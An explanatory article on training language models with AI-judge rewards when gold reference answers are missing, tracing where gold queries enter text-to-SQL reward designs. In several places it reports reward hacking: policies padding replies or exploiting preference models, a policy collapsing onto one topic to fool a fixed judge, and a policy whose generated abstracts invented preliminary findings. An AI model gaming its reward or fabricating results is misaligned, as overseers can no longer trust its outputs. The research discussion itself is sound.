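# Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback Without Gold Reference Answers

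## What are AI feedback, an AI judge and a gold reference?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a language model, called the policy, using grades from another model, called the judge, rather than from a person. The judge receives a task and one or more of the policy's outputs, and returns a score or a preference that serves as the training reward. Much of the method's appeal is its lower cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

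Many of these schemes also give the judge a gold reference, which is an output that already counts as correct. The judge can then grade an answer by comparing it with the reference, which is usually easier than working out from scratch whether the answer is right. But someone must supply a reference for every training task, and a great many tasks don't have one.

### A question for a database

Text-to-SQL means translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Suppose a shop keeps two tables. The `orders` table lists orders 1 and 2, both from a customer named Lee. The `items` table shows that order 1 had one item at 10 and one at 20, and order 2 had a single item at 30. Someone asks how much Lee spends per order on average.

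The right query first adds up each order and then averages the totals:

```sql
SELECT AVG(total)
FROM (SELECT o.order_id, SUM(i.price) AS total
      FROM orders o JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
      WHERE o.customer = 'Lee'
      GROUP BY o.order_id) AS t;
```

Both orders come to 30, so it returns 30. In text-to-SQL a query like this, accepted as the right translation of the question, is the gold query. Here is a wrong one:

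```sql
SELECT AVG(i.price)
FROM orders o JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.customer = 'Lee';
```

The query returns 20, the average price of an item. It runs without error, joins the right tables and picks out the right customer. It is also shorter and tidier than the gold query, so someone skimming the two might well prefer it.

### The training loop

To train on this question, the developer gives the policy the question and a description of the tables and has it sample several queries, such as four. Each query receives a reward. The update adjusts the policy's weights to make queries with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. The process then repeats with the next question. The policy doesn't need to see the gold query because it learns only from the rewards, so it learns from incorrect rewards just as effectively as from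 correct ones.

The most common recipe for the update step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average as that expectation. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

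$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the reward depends only on the finished output, every token in that output gets the same advantage. The full objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, clips that ratio to limit the size of each step, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. The literature calls that copy the "reference policy", which is unrelated to gold references. If an output's reward is below the mean, its advantage is negative and the update makes it less likely, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains.

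Say one of the four sampled queries is right and the other three wrongly average the item prices. With a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right query gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Only differences between marks within the group matter, so a judge that marks every query two points too high does no harm. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so a slight and perhaps accidental preference by the judge can count as much as a strong one. For example, marks of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.0 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0.

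If all four rewards are the same, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (The formula then divides zero by zero. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which normalises over a whole batch, sets the result to zero in that case.) This happens when the policy gets everything right, when it gets everything wrong, and when a judge gives every answer the same mark. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to assess image quality, nearly 16% of groups (3,282 of 20,832) had identical rewards.

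*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this by sampling extra prompts and discarding those where the outputs are all right or all wrong. Adding the filter raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The filter requires extra sampling, and its effect on training time depends on the set-up. *DAPO* reached the same performance sooner with it, while *MR-IQA-2* needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more time per pass through the data, and went back to plain GRPO.

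Dropping these groups also biases the advantages in the groups that remain. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simpler version of the advantage, without the division. If the policy solves a question 10% of the time, a correct answer should have an advantage of 1 minus 0.1, or 0.9. But with eight samples per group, any group that produces an update has at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125 and the correct answer's advantage is at most 0.875. As a result, training reinforces correct answers to hard questions too little and penalises wrong answers to easy questions too little.

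All of this assumes that the reward tracks correctness. If four wrong queries are checked against a known result, they all score zero and contribute nothing to the policy update. A judge might score the same queries 4, 6, 6 and 7, which would shift the policy towards the wrong query that scored highest. This is sometimes intended, since that query may be closer to correct, and text-to-SQL researchers add partial rewards for this reason. But a judge can also reinforce errors in cases where an exact check would have no effect.

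### AI feedback before references

The method was first used on tasks where a single correct output makes little sense. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, using no human labels for harm. They gave a feedback model a conversation, two candidate replies and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities the model assigned to the two replies became the label. The team combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a preference model on the mixture to supply the reward. With too much training, the policy learned unwanted ways to score well with the preference model, such as replying harshly or padding its replies with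 lines like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Lee and colleagues then asked whether AI labels could replace human ones for helpfulness too. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% of replies rated harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback.

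They also tried direct-RLAIF, a shorter method that skips the preference model. The judge rates each output from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The reward uses no reference, and the method's summaries beat the baseline's 74% of the time.

AI feedback worked here at least partly because success was measured by which summary evaluators preferred, so nobody had to know the right summary. The dataset did contain summaries written by people, but evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those 79% of the time. A judge that rewarded resemblance to the human summaries would have pushed the policy to imitate summaries that evaluators usually liked less than its own.

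An answer can be preferred and still be wrong, as 20 would be for the question about the shop's customer. Researchers introduced references when they began asking judges to assess correctness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language models as graders, includes an evaluation prompt that supplies a reference answer and tells the judge to start by comparing the assistant's answer with it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) links the later use of references in training to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. It writes the change as an extra argument to the reward function, from R(q, r), which depends on the question and the response, to R(q, gt, r), which also depends on the ground truth.

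### Answer keys and two kinds of judge

A gold reference does not always need a judge. When the final answer is short and definite, a program can check it against an answer key of gold answers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained on mathematics this way, with the policy writing its final answer in a fixed format, and on programming problems by running the code against test cases. The developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. The *DAPO* team used a language model to rewrite mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, which makes parsing errors unlikely.

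The text-to-SQL equivalent is execution match, which runs the policy's query and the gold query on the same database and compares the results, here 20 and 30. *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) trained with GRPO on a mixture of rewards that included execution match.

Many correct answers do not match an answer key. Su and colleagues found that rules could verify only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, and 45.4% of questions across a wider range of subjects. Their reference answers in mathematics averaged between 34 and 54 words and often included reasoning. So they used a reference-based judge, a language model that receives the expert's answer along with the policy's and decides whether the two match. Pourreza and colleagues also used a reference-based judge, which received the gold query and graded only queries that had failed execution match, so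 that a nearly correct query could score higher than a nonsensical one.

A reference-free judge receives only the task and the output. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of judge with one that also receives a reference answer. The paper trained one policy with each, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model and using GPT-4o-mini to score outputs from 1 to 10. Training with the reference answers produced the better policy.

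One training run can combine several kinds of reward. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training scored reasoning against an answer key. It scored helpfulness without references, using a reward model trained on another model's preferences between pairs of answers. This stage used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without doing the task better.

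*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a reference-free judge has no source of truth beyond its own ability to solve the task, so it must in effect answer the question before it can grade an answer. This hypothesis covers tasks with a single answer and judges without scoring criteria or outside evidence. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues instead that a judge with a finished answer in its prompt scores how plausible that answer looks. The two accounts differ on the shop example. If the judge could have written the gold query itself, the first account implies that it should reject a query that averages item prices, while the second implies that it may still accept it.

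### How a judge goes wrong

A judge that accepts or rejects outputs can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish these mistakes. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Accepting the query that returns 20 is a false positive. Rejecting a query that divides the customer's total spending by the number of orders, which also gives 30, would lower the true-positive rate.

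Zhou measured both for a small model, Qwen3-4B, that judged its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems without a reference. The answers were in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the rates before any training come to this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 201 | 8 | 209 |
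| Wrong answers | 515 | 276 | 791 |
| Total | 716 | 284 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 96% of correct outputs (the true-positive rate) and 65% of wrong ones (the false-positive rate). If a policy is right 21% of the time, the judge accepts 72% of all its outputs (the pass rate), and most of those are wrong.

How much this matters depends on the policy as well as the judge. If the policy were right 90% of the time and the judge had the same two error rates, only about 7% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

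The two rates also determine how clearly the rewards in a training group separate correct answers from wrong ones. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, a correct answer in Zhou's setting earns 0.96 on average and a wrong one 0.65. The gap is 0.31, compared with 1 for a perfect answer key. The rewards still favor correct answers on average, but the 0.65 is an average over the wrong answers the policy gives at the start, and training can change which ones it gives.

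## Where do gold answers enter a reward given by an AI judge?

A judge's error rates matter most when the judge is the only source of reward, but text-to-SQL training usually has other sources. Reasoning-SQL, by Pourreza and colleagues, combines an AI judge with five other rewards. The paper prints both the judge's prompt and the training algorithm, so we can trace every use of the gold query. It appears in four of the six rewards and in the policy's training prompts.

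### The six rewards in Reasoning-SQL

The reward for a query is a weighted sum of six terms, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = 3\,r_{\text{exec}} + 2\,r_{\text{judge}} + r_{\text{syntax}} + r_{\text{schema}} + r_{\text{n-gram}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

- The execution term is 1 if the query returns the same result as the gold query, and 0 otherwise.
- The judge term is a language model's grade for the query.
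- The syntax term is 1 if the query runs without an error, whatever it returns.
- The schema term measures how closely the query's tables and columns match those in the gold query.
- The n-gram term measures how many pairs of neighbouring words the query shares with the gold query.
- The format term is 1 if the policy puts its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags.

The schema and n-gram terms both use Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

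Take the wrong query from the shop example, which averages item prices and returns 20. It helps to score a correct query next to it, one that doesn't copy the gold query's wording:

```sql
SELECT SUM(i.price) / COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id)
FROM orders o JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.customer = 'Lee';
```

This query divides Lee's total spending by the number of orders and returns 30, so it passes execution match, while the wrong query fails. Both queries run without error, and both earn the format point if the policy used the tags.

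The schema term gives both queries a score of 1 because they use the same two tables and four columns as the gold query. It doesn't measure what a query does with those columns, which is where the wrong query makes its mistake.

The n-gram term actually prefers the wrong query. Splitting at spaces and ignoring semicolons, the gold query has 26 distinct word pairs and the wrong query has 15. They share 13 of the 28 pairs that appear in either, which gives 0.46. The correct query also shares 13 pairs with the gold query, but it has more pairs of its own, so it scores 13/31, or 0.42. (Other ways of splitting the text would change these figures.)

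| Term | Weight | Needs the gold query? | Wrong query | Correct query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 3 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Judge | 2 | Yes | between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Syntax | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Schema | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| N-gram | 1 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Format | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 3.46 to 5.46 | 8.42 |

An exact copy of the gold query would score 9. Pourreza and colleagues chose the weights so that no incorrect query can outscore a correct one. This holds for outputs in the right format, where a correct query gets at least 7 (3 for execution, 2 for the judge, and 1 each for syntax and format) before any credit for overlap, while an incorrect one gets at most 6.

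### The judge's two uses of the gold query

The judge grades only queries that fail execution match. For the rest, the algorithm sets the judge term to 1 without calling the judge. The gold query appears again in the judge's prompt, along with the question, the candidate and any hint from the dataset. The instruction is to evaluate the candidate "by comparing it to the ground truth (gold) query".

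So the judge only scores how wrong the failed queries are and doesn't determine whether a query is correct. Overly generous scores do limited damage here, because even the judge's maximum score leaves a wrong query below every correct one.

The prompt specifies a judge score from 0 to 2, while the algorithm has a judge term from 0 to 1 and doubles it. The prompt's score probably already includes the weight. If the system doubled a score of 2, a near miss could reach 8 and outscore a correct query with unusual wording, an outcome the weights are supposed to prevent.

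Deleting the gold query from the prompt would leave the judge with the question, the hint, the candidate and twelve rules for writing SQL, but no description of the database and no query results. Some of the rules would still be useful, such as checking that the query meets every condition in the question. Others are matters of style, such as preferring joins to nested `SELECT` statements. In the shop example, the gold query has a nested `SELECT` and the wrong query has a plain join, so without the gold query this rule would favour the wrong one.

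The last use of gold is in the prompt, not the reward. A real database may have too many tables to fit in a small model's prompt, so Pourreza and colleagues had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pick out the relevant ones. During training they added whatever tables and columns the gold query used, in case Gemini had left any out. Nobody can do this when the system is in use, because there is no gold query. When the researchers gave the trained 7-billion-parameter model the correct schema at test time, its accuracy rose from 64.01% to 70.66%.

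### What the "only RLAIF" run measured

The paper trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with different combinations of these rewards. It tested the results on the development set of BIRD, a benchmark of questions about realistic databases. The set has 1,534 questions, so the percentages convert into whole numbers of correct answers:

| Reward used in training | Execution accuracy | Questions correct |
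|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 58.73% | 901 |
| Execution only | 62.32% | 956 |
| Execution, syntax, schema and n-gram | 63.75% | 978 |
| "Only RLAIF" | 63.75% | 978 |
| All rewards | 64.01% | 982 |

RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In the fourth row, training on the judge alone beat training on execution match, which at first glance looks promising for anyone without gold queries.

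But the judge had the gold query, which is in the only judge prompt the appendix gives. If the run also followed the published algorithm, every query that matched the gold result automatically got a judge term of 1. In that case, "only RLAIF" means execution match plus partial credit for near misses. The row supports the narrower claim that a graded comparison with the gold query works at least as well as an all-or-nothing one.

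Even that claim rests on 22 questions, with a single figure for each configuration. The judge's own contribution is even less clear, because adding its reward to the others gained four questions, which could easily be chance. With the correct schema in the prompt, the gain was somewhat larger, from 69.94% to 70.66%. Comparing strings with the gold query takes much less compute than calling a language model, and it gave most of the same benefit here.

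### Deleting every term that needs gold

Now suppose a developer has the questions and the database but no gold queries. The execution, schema and n-gram terms are impossible to compute. The judge term goes as well, at least in this form. What remains is

$$r = r_{\text{syntax}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

This reward gives a score of 2 to the correct query, the wrong query, and `SELECT 1;`, which has nothing to do with Lee.

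Suppose a group of four queries contains the correct query above and three that average the item prices, and the judge gives each wrong query 0.5. With the full reward, each wrong query scores 4.46 and the correct one scores 8.42. Reasoning-SQL's algorithm subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about −0.99 for each wrong query and +2.97 for the correct one. With the reduced reward, all four advantages are zero.

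The reduced reward still provides a training signal when a query fails to run, but this leaves little room for improvement because 93% of the untrained model's queries already passed the syntax check. A policy could reach a perfect score under this reward without getting any better at answering questions.

Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, give a general form of this point. For a reward R and a type of error e, they define the reward's sensitivity to the error as

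$$\text{RES}(R,e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error absent}]\,\big|$$

If the reward's sensitivity to an error is zero, queries with the error get the same average advantage as queries without it, so training does not systematically discourage the error. Among well-formed queries that run, the reduced reward has zero sensitivity to every mistake about what the question means, including averaging the wrong thing.

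The paper illustrates this with a simulation of GRPO in which two error probabilities stand in for a language model. One error, an unnecessary join, never changed the query's result, while the other, a wrong filter condition, usually did. Under an execution reward, wrong filters fell from 30% of queries to 0.4% over 2,000 steps, but unnecessary joins stayed at 20%. Without gold answers, the reward would also fail to penalize a query that averages the wrong thing, so training would not reduce that error either.

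Even with zero sensitivity, the error rate can change if the error correlates with something the reward does measure. For example, short queries may fail less often than long ones, and the wrong query in the shop example is the shorter one.

### Other ways of comparing with the gold query

Reasoning-SQL is typical in this respect. Before proposing its own reward, *Progress-SQL* (2026) reviews earlier ones and describes the usual reward as "a one-shot measurement between the generated SQL and the gold SQL", although the designs differ in what they measure.

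Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur (2025), in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model, o3-mini, in two ways. As a judge, it puts each query into a class from "Very bad" to "Excellent", and the prompt reserves "Excellent" for a query that is perfect and matches the true one. It also counts the changes needed to turn the policy's query into the true query. If it counts x changes, the reward is

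$$\frac{1}{x+1}$$

An exact copy of the gold query earns 1, a query one edit away earns 0.5, and a query nine edits away earns 0.1. The paper calls this an execution-based reward, but the prompt asks the judge to count textual edits. A query that divides Lee's spending by the number of orders gives the right answer, but turning it into the gold query would take many edits, so a judge that followed the instructions would give it a low reward.

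The paper's tests of different reward combinations give little evidence on whether this matters. Training Qwen with string matching alone produced 9.1% accuracy on BIRD. Adding the judge's classes raised this to 10.8%, and using all four of the paper's rewards raised it to 15.5%. For a compressed Llama model, accuracy barely changed (8.2%, 8.6% and 8.0%). The researchers lacked full access to the databases, so o3-mini, which had graded the policy in training, also did the final grading by comparing queries with the reference.

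At Scale AI, Roy Dipta, Kalmath and Husmann (2025), in *When RLHF Meets Text2SQL*, gave the judge more information: the policy's query, the gold query and the results of running both. The judge grades the policy's query out of 50. Running queries slows training down, so the team tried removing the results while keeping both queries in the prompt. The trained model did worse. They suggest that a judge can't tell what a query will return from a database it knows nothing about.

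Elsewhere, the gold query often does several jobs at once:

- *TRUST-SQL* (2026) trains an agent that has to explore an unfamiliar database before it writes a query. A query earns 1 if its result matches the gold result, 0.2 if it merely runs, and 0 if it fails. A separate reward compares the tables and columns the agent found with the minimal set in the gold query.
- *DualSQL* (2026) likewise rewards both the choice of tables and columns and the final query by comparison with the gold query. It even uses the gold query to decide how to compare results. If the gold query contains `ORDER BY`, the rows have to come back in the right order, and otherwise their order doesn't matter.
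- Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Table*, define a reward for pointing to the right columns, which for text-to-SQL come from the gold query. The formula multiplies this reward by the score for a correct result, so that a policy can't earn points for good column choices and a wrong answer. Without gold the whole product disappears, and only the format reward remains.

All of these designs assume that the gold query is right. Execution match also counts a query as correct whenever it returns the gold result, but a wrong query can do so by accident, as *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) shows.

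### Comparing queries without running them

*Graph-Reward-SQL* (Weng, Song et al., 2025) computes rewards without a database, because running every candidate query during training is slow and someone has to build and maintain the databases. Its main reward, GMNScore, compares the structure of two queries instead.

A tool called Apache Calcite first turns each query into a tree of operations, such as joining two tables, filtering rows or adding up a column. The conversion also tidies the query into a standard form, so that many differences in wording disappear. A neural network trained on pairs of queries then reads the two trees together and turns each into a list of numbers. The closer the two lists, the more likely it is that the queries do the same thing. If d is the distance between them, the reward is

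$$\max(0,\ 1-d)$$

with penalties of −1 for a syntax error and −0.6 for a query that Calcite can't convert.

In the shop example, the gold query's tree contains a step that adds up each order before averaging, and the wrong query's tree doesn't. The trees differ whatever rows the tables contain, but execution match depends on the rows. If every order contained exactly one item, both queries would return the same number. Weng and colleagues give a similar example, in which `age > 34` and `age >= 34` return the same result because nobody in the data is exactly 34.

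To make that comparison, though, GMNScore needs the gold query's tree. In their survey of text-to-SQL rewards, Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues say that the method avoids execution but still needs gold SQL. In one way it is more demanding than execution match, which needs only the gold query's result.

Weng and colleagues compared several rewards by training two DeepSeek-Coder models on questions from Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark. They tested on Spider and BIRD, leaving out BIRD's hints. These are the percentages of questions each model got right:

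| Reward used in training | 1.3B, Spider | 1.3B, BIRD | 6.7B, Spider | 6.7B, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 57.74 | 13.30 | 69.05 | 21.71 |
| Preference model | 61.41 | 14.21 | 67.99 | 22.23 |
| Execution | 65.28 | 17.21 | 71.66 | 26.66 |
| GMNScore | 67.70 | 16.10 | 72.44 | 26.14 |

GMNScore did better than execution on Spider and slightly worse on BIRD, so it looks like a fair substitute for running the queries. A second reward, StepRTM, also needs the gold query. It gives the policy credit after each named step in a query, based on the share of the gold query's tree that the steps so far have covered. Adding StepRTM, along with some initial training in writing queries in steps, brought the smaller model to 68.67% on Spider and 21.97% on BIRD.

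The preference model in the table is a language model that scores a query from the question alone. No gold query goes into its prompt. It learned to score from pairs of queries, one that had returned the gold result and one that hadn't, with a loss that falls as the gap between their scores widens in the right direction:

$$-\log \frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+}+e^{r^-}}$$

Here r⁺ is the score for the correct query and r⁻ the score for the other. This moves the need for gold to an earlier stage, when the developer trains the judge. *GradeSQL* (2025) does the same for a model that picks the best of several candidate queries after training is over. (A rubric that someone writes from a reference answer also uses gold in advance.)

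In this comparison, using gold answers early was a poor substitute for having them available when the reward was given. The preference model was the weakest reward in the table, and the larger policy trained with it averaged 45.11% over the two benchmarks, slightly below its starting average of 45.38%. The preference model was built on the small 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, so a stronger one might have done better.

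### Gold results without gold queries

A developer may know the answer to a question without having a query that produces it. For example, the shop's owner might know that Lee spends 30 per order but not know how to write SQL. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) trained on such answers in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, using questions about athletes, tournaments and medals.

A query that fails to run gets −100. A query that runs gets 1, plus up to 100 for the share of the right answer it returns, plus 1,000 if the result is exactly right. The query that returns 20 for Lee would score 1, and any query that returned 30 would score 1,101. Unlike a comparison of wording or structure, this reward doesn't penalise a correct query for being written differently from the gold one.

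The exact reward values hardly matter in this set-up, only which query scored higher. The researchers sampled two queries per question and divided by the standard deviation of their rewards, which always gives equal and opposite advantages. These advantages are the same whether the rewards are 1 and 1,101 or 1 and 2.

After training on 2,961 questions, a 7-billion-parameter model called SQLCoder answered 49.83% of test questions exactly, up from 31.49%. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family scored close to that, at 52.08%. The share of SQLCoder's queries that failed to run fell from 25.43% to 14.71%. A second model, CodeGemma, also produced fewer failing queries after training, but it didn't answer more questions correctly.

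This shows that a policy can learn to write SQL from a reward that doesn't use gold queries. It is weaker evidence that one can do without gold queries altogether, because the dataset's creators used templates to produce questions and queries in pairs, then ran the queries to get the answers. Kulkarni and Srikumar set the queries aside and kept the answers. A person could work out the answers by hand for a small table, but the obvious way to find the right answer in a database with millions of rows is to write the right query.

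### VeriFree and the probability of the reference

Some methods that drop the judge still depend on a reference answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VeriFree for questions in subjects such as chemistry, law and economics, where a program can't easily determine whether two answers mean the same thing. Such questions are usually handled with a reference-based judge, but VeriFree instead measures how likely the policy was to produce the reference answer.

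The policy first writes its reasoning, z, about a question x. In ordinary training it would then write an answer y, and a checker would compare it with the reference y\*. VeriFree discards the policy's answer, puts the reference in its place and calculates the probability that the policy would have written it:

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The justification takes one step. Suppose only one answer is correct, and it earns 1 while every other answer earns 0. Then the expected reward for a piece of reasoning is

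$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

because every term except the one for y\* is zero. If the policy's reasoning about Lee's orders makes "30" 80% likely, sampling and checking an answer would give a reward of 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.8 every time. The average is the same, with less noise.

The gold answer also enters the update itself, which has two parts:

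$$R\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The first part makes reasoning that leads to the reference answer more likely. In practice, the method subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward in this part. The second part trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning. VeriFree therefore trains the policy directly on the text of the gold answer, while in most of the methods above the policy learns about the gold answer only through its rewards.

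The weight R in front of the second part weakens training on the correct answer when the reasoning doesn't support it. If the reasoning arrives at 7 apples when the correct answer is 6, two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, would still train the policy at full strength to write "6" after it, which may teach the policy to ignore its own reasoning. In VeriFree, this training is weak because the policy gives "6" a low probability after that reasoning.

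On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a reference-based judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored about the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree can therefore drop the judge without losing accuracy, which saves the memory the judge would use.

The derivation requires a single correct answer, written in a single way. If the reference is "8/5", a policy that puts nearly all its probability on "1.6" gets almost no reward. Zhou and colleagues found that training worked well anyway, but they had filtered their roughly 61,000 training questions to keep only those with answers shorter than seven tokens. A SQL query is much longer and has many correct versions. VeriFree would reward reasoning that leads to one particular wording if the reference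 were a gold query, and would train the policy to predict what the database contains if the reference were the gold result.

### A judge that learns from references

In Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the judge is reference-free when scoring because it receives only the task and the policy's answer. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) trains the judge alongside the policy to distinguish reference answers from the policy's current answers. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to the policy's answer being a reference. As the policy improves, its answers become harder to distinguish from references, and the judge has to detect subtler differences.

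The reward can track correctness even though nobody labels an answer right or wrong. Each generated answer enters the judge's training along with the reference for the same task, so the two kinds are about equally common. For a fixed policy, the ideal judge would then output

$$D(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + p_{\text{policy}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the two probabilities are how often the references and the policy give answer y to task x. In a multiplication problem, the references always give the right product, so a wrong product earns 0. If the policy gives the right product a quarter of the time, that answer earns 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Once the policy is always right, the answer earns 0.5 and the judge can only guess. This is roughly what happened when Bou and colleagues trained on four-digit multiplication, where the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as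 the policy's rose.

A real judge won't match this ideal, partly because it answers with a single token and can't write out any working. Larger judges came closer to it. The researchers tried three tasks for which a program could check the answers, and used the program only for testing. In Countdown-Code the policy has to reach a target number using each of a set of numbers once, and in the chemistry task it has to turn a text description of a molecule's structure into a formula. The table gives the share of test answers that were correct:

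| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks answers | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| Imitating the references | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |

The smaller judges had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively, and the larger ones had 4, 32 and 32 billion. RAL with a large judge matched or beat training with the checking program, though it also trained for longer. RAL may have had an advantage on the chemistry task because it can give different scores to different wrong answers, while a program gives them all zero. But on that task, training the policy to imitate the references worked better than any form of reinforcement learning.

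RAL's reward measures how much an answer resembles the references. This is the same as measuring correctness when there is only one right answer, but when there are several, a correct answer can get a low reward because it differs from the references. In text-to-SQL, for example, an ideal judge would give no reward to a correct query of a kind that the people who wrote the gold queries never use. Each Countdown-Code problem has several right answers, and the judge could still distinguish the policy's answers from references at the end of training. Bou and colleagues think this may partly reflect differences between correct solutions.

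The gap is wider in their last experiment, where the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals from the title alone. Biomedical scientists compared each one with a real abstract and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, so they did no better than guessing. They made this mistake 44% of the time with the same policy before RAL training, and 37% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the three leading commercial models tested. The trained policy's abstracts were convincing partly because they described preliminary findings, which the policy must have made up because it had none to report.

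RAL also needs its references throughout training, because a judge that stops learning is easier to exploit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a policy to write research abstracts against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. For each abstract the policy wrote, the judge also saw a randomly chosen real one and had to say which was real. The reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The judge always had a real abstract to compare against, but a random example isn't a gold reference, because it doesn't show what a right answer to the particular task would be.

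None of these methods needs gold once training is over and the model is in use. Before that, they all need it somewhere:

| Method | Gold it needs | When the gold enters | Does the scorer receive gold with each output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and colleagues: Reasoning-SQL | Query | At every reward, and in the policy's training prompts | Yes |
| Stoisser and colleagues: classes and edit counts | Query | At every reward | Yes |
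| Roy Dipta and colleagues: grade out of 50 | Query and its result | At every reward | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues: GMNScore | Query, but no database | At every reward | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues: preference model | Results | While training the judge | No |
| *GradeSQL*: choosing among candidates | Results | While training the judge | No |
| Kulkarni and Srikumar: answers only | Results | At every reward | Yes, but the scorer is a program |
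| Zhou and colleagues: VeriFree | Short answer | At every reward, and in the update itself | There is no separate scorer |
| Bou and colleagues: RAL | Reference answers | Throughout training, when the judge updates | No |

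## Why do judges grade better when they are shown a correct answer?

A gold reference lets the judge compare answers instead of working out the correct one. Suppose the policy replies that Lee spends 20 per order, but the gold answer is 30. A judge that sees the gold answer only has to notice that the numbers differ. Without it, the judge has to recognise that 20 is the average price of an item, and then needs the rows of both tables to calculate 30.

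The grading prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) instructs the judge to accept an answer only if it is "semantically equivalent" to the reference, and not to "rely on external knowledge." This task is easier than grading without a reference because, in principle, a judge could do it on a chemistry question without knowing any chemistry.

Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some judgement. Under the guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" is wrong if the reference is "December 20", but "December 20, in Paris" is right as long as the extra detail isn't false. Paris isn't in the reference, so the grader has to know whether that detail is true or look it up.

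### How good does the judge have to be?

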